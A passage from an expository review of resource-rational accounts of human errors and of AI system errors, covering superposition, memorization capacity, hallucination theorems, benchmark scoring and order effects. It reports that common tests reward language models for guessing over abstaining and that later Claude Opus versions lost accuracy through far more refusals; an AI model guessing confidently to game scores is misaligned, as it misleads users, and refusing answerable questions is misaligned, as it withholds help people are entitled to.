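Lieder and Griffiths reply that other researchers have published rational models of belief polarization. In some of these models, people who see evidence against their view conclude that the source of the evidence is unreliable. But that does not explain Batson's result, because only the people who accepted the report became more convinced of their view. Wilson's memory-limited agents don't explain it either, since they never count contrary evidence in favour of their view. A need to protect the belief seems a better explanation than a shortage of memory or time.

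In a second case, from perception, an experiment by Won and colleagues found that a 250-gram box felt heavier when people lifted it alone than when they lifted it together with two 30-gram boxes of the same size. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people estimate volume and density separately, pull each estimate towards a typical value, and multiply the results.

Whether this reproduces the illusion depends on the strength of each pull. We can measure volume in boxes and take the typical volume to be 2 boxes and the typical density to be 200 grams per box.

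| Pull towards the typical value | Single box | All three boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Volume halfway, density halfway | 1.5 × 225 = 338 g | 2.5 × 152 = 379 g |
| Volume three quarters, density halfway | 1.75 × 225 = 394 g | 2.25 × 152 = 341 g |

The illusion appears only when the pull on volume is stronger. The explanation may be right, but it shows why Rahnev asks for parameters to be fixed in advance. To test it, researchers would have to use a separate task to measure how strongly people pull each estimate, and then predict how heavy the boxes will feel.

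### Choosing sources that agree

Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, defend one form of confirmation bias, the habit of choosing sources that lean towards one's existing view. In their model, one of two hypotheses is true, and the agent can consult sources with different leanings. Hypotheses and sources each have a position, given as an angle. If hypothesis k is true, a source at angle θ gives a "yes" with probability

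cos²((θ − θₖ)/2),

where θₖ is the position of the hypothesis. An agent with no initial preference should consult a neutral source. As the agent becomes more confident in one hypothesis, the source that minimises its chance of error moves closer to that hypothesis.

In one of Brody and colleagues' examples, the hypotheses are 45 degrees apart. At that angle, an agent that starts undecided and always chooses the best source is wrong 31% of the time after one observation and 5% after ten. Brody and colleagues emphasise that this error falls exponentially, whereas it falls much more slowly with the fixed source they use for comparison. But that source is very weak, with a 47% chance of "yes" under one hypothesis and 58% under the other. With a fixed neutral source from the 45-degree example, error also falls exponentially, though at half the rate, and the agent is still wrong 11% of the time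 after ten observations.

They also find that the agent needs to remember only its latest result, because its confidence after n observations is the same whatever the earlier results were. But that confidence depends on n, so the agent has to keep count or store its current confidence. Hellman and Cover would include the count or the confidence in the agent's memory.

The result depends on the unusual assumption that the sources have no joint probability distribution, which means the order in which the agent consults them can change its conclusion. Brody and colleagues model this with the mathematics of quantum probability, but do not claim that the brain is a quantum computer. They also assume that no source is trying to deceive the agent, and warn that confirmation bias can be harmful if one is. Their agent responds correctly to every answer it gets, so the model does not justify misreading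 or dismissing evidence against one's views.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

A resource explanation is much more convincing if researchers measure the limit in one task and then use it to predict the size of an error in another. If a separate test shows that someone has four memory states, the model predicts that this person will identify the soil correctly 77% of the time, and a score of 65% would count against it. Lieder and Griffiths recommend measuring single capacities, such as memory span or processing speed, in people who are trying their best. If researchers have to estimate a limit from the same data they are explaining, they should test the model on something it was not designed to fit. Sims's test on spoken consonants comes close to this ideal.

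Researchers can also relax the limit and see whether the error shrinks. Different explanations lead to different expectations.

| Change | If people misunderstand probability | If thinking is costly | If a simple rule avoids overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time or higher rewards | Little change | Smaller error | Little change |
| Much more data | Little change | Little change | A switch to a richer rule |
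| Teaching the relevant statistics | Smaller error | Little change, unless it provides an easier method | Little change |

The anchoring experiments with bus times support the explanation that people limit their thinking to save time or effort, since people adjusted further when errors carried larger penalties. Tversky and Kahneman had found no such effect when they paid people for accuracy. But such a null result doesn't rule out a resource limit, because payment can't give more memory to someone whose memory is already full. To test for a fixed limit, researchers have to change the load, for example by giving people fewer things to remember.

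Some theories of perception hold that people represent uncertainty as a full probability distribution, but people often behave as if they used something simpler. In *Beyond Suboptimality*, Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025) made shortcuts less and less effective across three experiments. Models with simple representations fitted participants' choices best when shortcuts worked, and models with complex representations fitted best when shortcuts did not work. Participants were therefore not limited to simple representations. The result supports resource rationality in a broad sense, although it shows only that people adapted in the right direction, which is weaker evidence than adapting by the optimal amount.

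The responses to the sketch of Dick are harder to explain as a way of saving effort. Participants already knew the proportion of engineers, so repeating that figure would have been easier and correct. A defender of the effort explanation could say that people rely on descriptions because they are usually informative, and that checking each one would take too much effort. To support this, researchers would need to measure how informative such descriptions are in everyday life and show that a habit of neglecting the proportions does better there than combining them with the description.

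## How designers of AI systems treat the errors

Designers of an AI system know how much memory it has, whereas psychologists have to infer the brain's limits from behaviour. Designers can also build a larger or smaller version of the system and see which errors change. They still disagree about which errors are unavoidable, partly because some of the published impossibility proofs cover less than their titles suggest.

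### Features that share dimensions

A neural network represents each input as a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the network's number of dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French". Each feature has its own direction, and the network adds the directions of all the features present.

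Suppose the garden controller watches for three rare faults (a blocked pipe, a stuck valve and a leak) but can store only two numbers. It gives each fault an arrow one unit long in a plane, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart, and stores the two coordinates of the sum of the arrows for the faults present. To read a fault back, it measures how far the stored point lies along that fault's arrow and treats any negative result as zero.

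| Faults present | Reading for pipe | Reading for valve | Reading for leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pipe and valve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The controller recovers a single fault exactly and two simultaneous faults at half strength. Three simultaneous faults cancel out, so the controller cannot distinguish a complete breakdown from a working system. This interference is a systematic error because the controller always understates faults that occur together.

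Sharing dimensions is still worthwhile if features rarely coincide. Suppose two features are each present 5% of the time, independently, and the network has one number for both. It can store +1 for the first feature and −1 for the second. This fails only when both are present, and causes an average of 0.005 mistakes per input. Recording one feature perfectly and always reporting the other as absent would cause ten times as many.

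Some overlap between directions is unavoidable. If d features of equal length share m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two (the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring its sign) is at least

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1))).

For three features in two dimensions, this lower bound on overlap is 0.5, so the controller's arrangement is the best possible. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it is 0.03, and for 40,000 features in 4,000 dimensions it is 0.015. In the small models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the typical overlap between strongly represented features also shrank in proportion to √(1/m), where m is the number of dimensions. Interference between these features therefore falls as networks get wider, though weakly represented features can keep large overlaps.

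The damage also depends on how the rest of the network reads the features. In the example where one number stores two features, a reader that can only multiply and add recovers at most half the variance of each feature, however rare they are. A reader that can also set negative values to zero recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer. Shi and colleagues report a similar gap for larger networks. If twice as many features are present at once, a linear reader needs roughly four times the width to recover every combination, while a method that searches for the few features present needs only about twice the width. A designer can therefore reduce the errors without removing the overlap.

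### How many facts fit in a network

A network's total capacity is easier to measure than the overlap between its features. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a network stores what it learns. When the data were random, the models could only memorize them, and storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. As the researchers increased the amount of data, models memorized until they reached capacity and then began to generalize.

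Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, also cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter. The founding year of an institution takes about 9 bits to store if there are 500 plausible years. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with a billion parameters could hold about 220 million to 400 million such dates if it stored nothing else.

Li tested whether better design fits more facts into a network of the same size by comparing models on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Across 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual knowledge had improved as fast as reasoning, the rise would have been about 1.3 points a month.

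The link with size comes partly from the test's design, because Li dropped questions that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one missed. That filter affects the flat trend over time less, so the trend is better evidence that storage is a real limit.

Extra computing time does little for a model that lacks a fact, but it can help a lot with logic problems. In 30 comparisons, letting a model reason before it answered factual questions raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average, and the benefit vanished for the most obscure facts. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave models a set of records and asked which two of up to 16 variables determined the outcome. As the number of variables grew, a model that had to answer immediately soon fell to chance or below, while one trained to reason at length stayed almost perfect. The first model failed because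 it hadn't finished the computation, so a designer can fix this kind of error without enlarging the network.

### A proof that every language model hallucinates

When a language model lacks a fact, it may output "I don't know" or a confident false statement, which researchers call a hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) argued that no language model that runs on a computer can avoid hallucinations. The proof is a diagonal argument, like the one about the controller whose circuit contradicts its display. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) presents a version of this proof.

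1. Take any list of language models that a computer could generate, and number the models. Number all possible questions too.
2. Find out what model 1 answers to question 1, what model 2 answers to question 2, and so on.
3. Define the true answer to each question as something different from the answer found in step 2.
4. Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question.

A longer version returns to each model over and over, which makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions.

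This result is weaker than it seems, because the proof defines the true answers so that they contradict the models. It gives no reason to think that questions about chemistry or birthdays have answers of this kind. The proof also applies to a model that always replies "I don't know", so its definition of hallucination must include refusals.

Errors can also be rare even if there are infinitely many of them. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, and its users might never notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this argument in reply to the theorem, as its title indicates.

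### Errors from training and from tests

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable and look for the cause in how companies train and test models. The first stage of training produces a base model, which has learned to match the distribution of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will produce errors even if its training text contains none.

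Their proof compares writing statements with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. The judge sees an equal mix of valid training text and random errors. If V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible errors, then

error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − V/E − δ,

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The proof goes as follows.

1. Use the language model as the judge. Call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E.
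2. Suppose this judge accepts a share s of the errors. There are s × E of them, and the model produces each with a probability above 1/E, so it produces one of them with a total probability above s.
3. Suppose the judge also rejects a share r of the valid text. A well-calibrated model puts about the same share of its own output below the threshold. Valid statements can make up at most V/E of that output, so the rest consists of errors.
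4. Add the errors from steps 2 and 3. Since half of the judge's cases are valid and half are errors, s + r is twice the judge's error rate.

Judging is hardest when the facts follow no pattern. If someone's birthday is not in a model's training data, the model cannot distinguish the right date from the other 364. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model's error rate is at least about the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 20% of birthday examples contain a birthday that appears only once, the exact formula gives a minimum error rate of 8% with a million training examples and 19% with a billion. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen.

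The bound applies only to calibrated models, and a finished product doesn't have to be calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after further training because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at an unknown birthday is right one time in 365, so it scores better on average than a refusal. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined scored answers this way.

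They propose stating a confidence target in each question and penalizing wrong answers accordingly. With a target of 90%, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and abstaining scores 0. A model that is 95% sure expects to gain 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points by answering, while a model that is 80% sure expects to lose 1 point and should abstain. They support this proposal with an argument about incentives, but did not train models under the new scoring to see whether hallucinations fell.

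### Why a limited memory accepts some falsehoods

A system that answers only what it knows has to remember which things it knows. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, use rate-distortion theory to calculate how much memory that takes. They assume conditions that should make hallucination easy to avoid: the training data contain no errors, every claim outside a finite list of facts counts as false, and the model may reject any claim. They also assume that the facts follow no pattern and that plausible false claims vastly outnumber them.

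The model gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1, and pays the usual logarithmic penalty for confidence in falsehoods and doubt about facts. Guo and Li prove that the best use of a limited memory is to give every fact the same high confidence, and to give exactly that confidence to a share q of the false claims as well. All other false claims get zero. The memory required is

log₂(1/q) bits per fact.

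With 2 bits per fact, the model accepts a quarter of all false claims. Each further bit halves that share, so accepting only 1% takes 6.6 bits per fact. An exact list of the facts can take far more. In one experiment, the facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and an exact list would need about 58 bits per string.

A stricter confidence threshold doesn't help this model, because the accepted falsehoods have the same confidence as the facts. A designer can instead use the same memory to build a model that forgets some facts. With 2.33 bits per fact, a model can recognize every fact and accept 20% of false claims, or recognize half the facts and accept 1% of them. As the number of possible claims grows without limit, a model with a fixed memory per fact can accept no falsehoods only if it rejects everything.

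Small networks that Guo and Li trained on the random strings behaved much as predicted. They gave some false strings the same high confidence as the true ones, and they used only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. Guo and Li then trained a language model with about two billion parameters to recognize real book numbers and random identification numbers. It came within 14% to 22% of the minimum. Its earlier training made it learn faster but did not noticeably improve the trade-off.

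The database of Kalai and colleagues is consistent with this theorem because it has enough memory for every entry. A designer can get the same benefit by letting a language model look up facts in outside documents, which Guo and Li also recommend. For facts that the network must store itself, the model can abstain, but doing so either takes more memory or makes it miss some facts it would otherwise have recognized.

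### Rates of error and refusal in 2026

Recent test results show that models' factual knowledge and their restraint in answering vary separately. In the late-2026 results of AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%. Two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The company defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not get right.

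MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, in an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis. A network that small lacks most obscure facts, so it must have declined nearly every question it could not answer. This supports Kalai and colleagues' claim that even a small model can abstain.

The most knowledgeable models often guess. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in those earlier results, at 67%, but a net score of only 43. Correct answers raise the net score, wrong ones lower it, and refusals don't affect it. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered 24% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% unanswered.

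More caution can also reduce the number of correct answers. On Li's questions, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus models fell from 73.5% for version 4.6 to 61.9% for version 4.8. Li attributes the decline mainly to refusals, which were far more frequent in the later versions. When wrong answers carried a mild penalty, the order of the versions largely reversed.

### Does reading from left to right force order effects?

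Most language models process text from left to right, so each word can draw on the words before it but not on those after it. *Bias by Necessity* argues that this gives early information an unavoidable advantage. It measures a word's advantage as the total attention the word receives, where attention is the weight the network gives to one word when processing another. The first word can receive attention from every position, while the last can receive it only from its own.

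The main proof assumes that the output depends on position as well as content. If reordering the input never changed the output, the output would depend only on which words were present, which contradicts the assumption. So there must be some input for which the order matters.

That assumption already amounts to the conclusion, and the last step doesn't depend on the model reading from left to right. A left-to-right model can also give the same output for every word order, for example if its final position takes a plain average of all the earlier words without recording their positions.

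The proof also does not show that early words have the advantage. In a text of three words, for example, the first two could attend only to themselves and the third only to the second. The first word would then receive a total attention of 1, the second 2 and the third 0. This pattern satisfies the rules about attention but contradicts the paper's claim that the advantage always falls from each position to the next, because the second word receives more attention than the first.

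The theorem about anchoring has a similar weakness. It states that a model's answer must carry some information about any number that came before the question. For a typical model, *Bias by Necessity* puts the minimum at 3.2 nats, or about 4.6 bits. But the anchor in the paper's own experiment was either a high number or a low one, so an answer could carry at most one bit of information about it. An answer can also carry information about the anchor without moving towards it.

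The cost of removing order effects is also lower than the paper's summary suggests. Averaging a model's answers over every possible order would remove them exactly, but ten items have about 3.6 million orders. The paper's own formula shows that a random sample is usually enough. With k sampled orders, the remaining error in a probability is on average at most

0.5 / √k,

however many items there are. A hundred runs bring it down to 0.05, and 2,500 runs to 0.01. A model that judges which of two answers is better needs only two runs, one for each order.

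Sorting the items alphabetically before the model sees them takes even less computation. A single run then gives the same answer whatever the original order, although the item that comes first alphabetically may still have an advantage. None of these methods removes the effect of an irrelevant number, because the number is still there in every order. They also don't apply where order carries meaning, as in a recipe.

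The measurements in *Bias by Necessity* are more useful than its theorems. The paper tested twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude-3 and Gemini-1.5, on questions that followed an irrelevant number. The six models whose results it lists had anchoring rates from 38% to 51%, and the studies it cites from 2025 and 2026 found rates from 17% to 57%. Some of that spread may come from differences between the tests, but it suggests that the size of the effect depends on more than the direction of reading. The twelve models are several generations older than Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, so their rates are a poor guide to current systems.

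### Inferring a user's memory limits

Designers also have to deal with the errors of the people who use their systems. If someone looks for a phone in the same room twice, an assistant that assumes the person has perfect memory may conclude that they want something else in that room. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, developed a method that allows for forgetting. It models the user as choosing the best action given a faulty memory, and it estimates how faulty the memory is from the user's actions.

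Zhu and colleagues tested the method in a simulated T-shaped maze. The user starts in a corridor, can look into a room at the bottom to see an object, and then has to walk to the arm of the T that contains the same object. At each step, each stored sighting of the object disappears from the user's memory with probability θ. They trained simulated users to do as well as possible with different values of θ.

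| Chance of forgetting per step | What the simulated user does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Looks once and goes straight to the correct arm |
| 0.4 | Looks for longer before leaving |
| 0.7 | Sets off, forgets, and goes back to check |
| 1 | Skips the room and picks an arm at random |

The extra looking at θ = 0.4 is a sensible response to forgetting. A single sighting has a 22% chance of lasting three steps, but if the user stores four copies, there is a 62% chance that at least one survives. Someone who assumed that the user had a perfect memory would think the extra looking was a waste of time.

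The assistant works backwards from such behaviour to the memory that would produce it.

1. Start with eleven possible values of θ, from 0 to 1, and treat them as equally likely.
2. For each value, simulate many versions of what the user might still remember.
3. Work out what a user with each of those memories would believe, and how likely that user would be to take the action that the assistant has just seen.
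4. Give more weight to the values and memories that made the action likely, and repeat after the next action.

The assistant therefore estimates both the user's general forgetfulness and what the user currently believes. Its estimate of θ had lost 90% of its initial error by step 45 and was off by less than 0.01 on average after 100 steps. Some values took longer to tell apart. When the true value was 0.4, for example, 0.6 remained a serious possibility for a while because the two lead to similar behaviour.

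Zhu and colleagues then let the assistant choose between doing nothing, reminding the user of the object for a small penalty, and recommending a move for a larger one. It learned to leave users alone if θ was 0.3 or less. For moderately forgetful users, it gave many more reminders and some recommendations, often just before the user chose an arm. If θ was 0.9 or more, it relied more on recommending moves, since the user would probably forget a reminder before using it.

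These results come only from simulated users who forgot in exactly the way the assistant expected. The assistant also knew the layout of the maze, the rules and the user's goal. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that real memory is probably more complicated than a fixed chance of forgetting. A real person might still remember the object clearly but go back to the room out of caution. If the assistant's hypotheses include only different degrees of forgetfulness, it will interpret this caution as poor memory. Berk's theorem on false models suggests that watching the person for longer may only make the assistant more confident in that interpretation.
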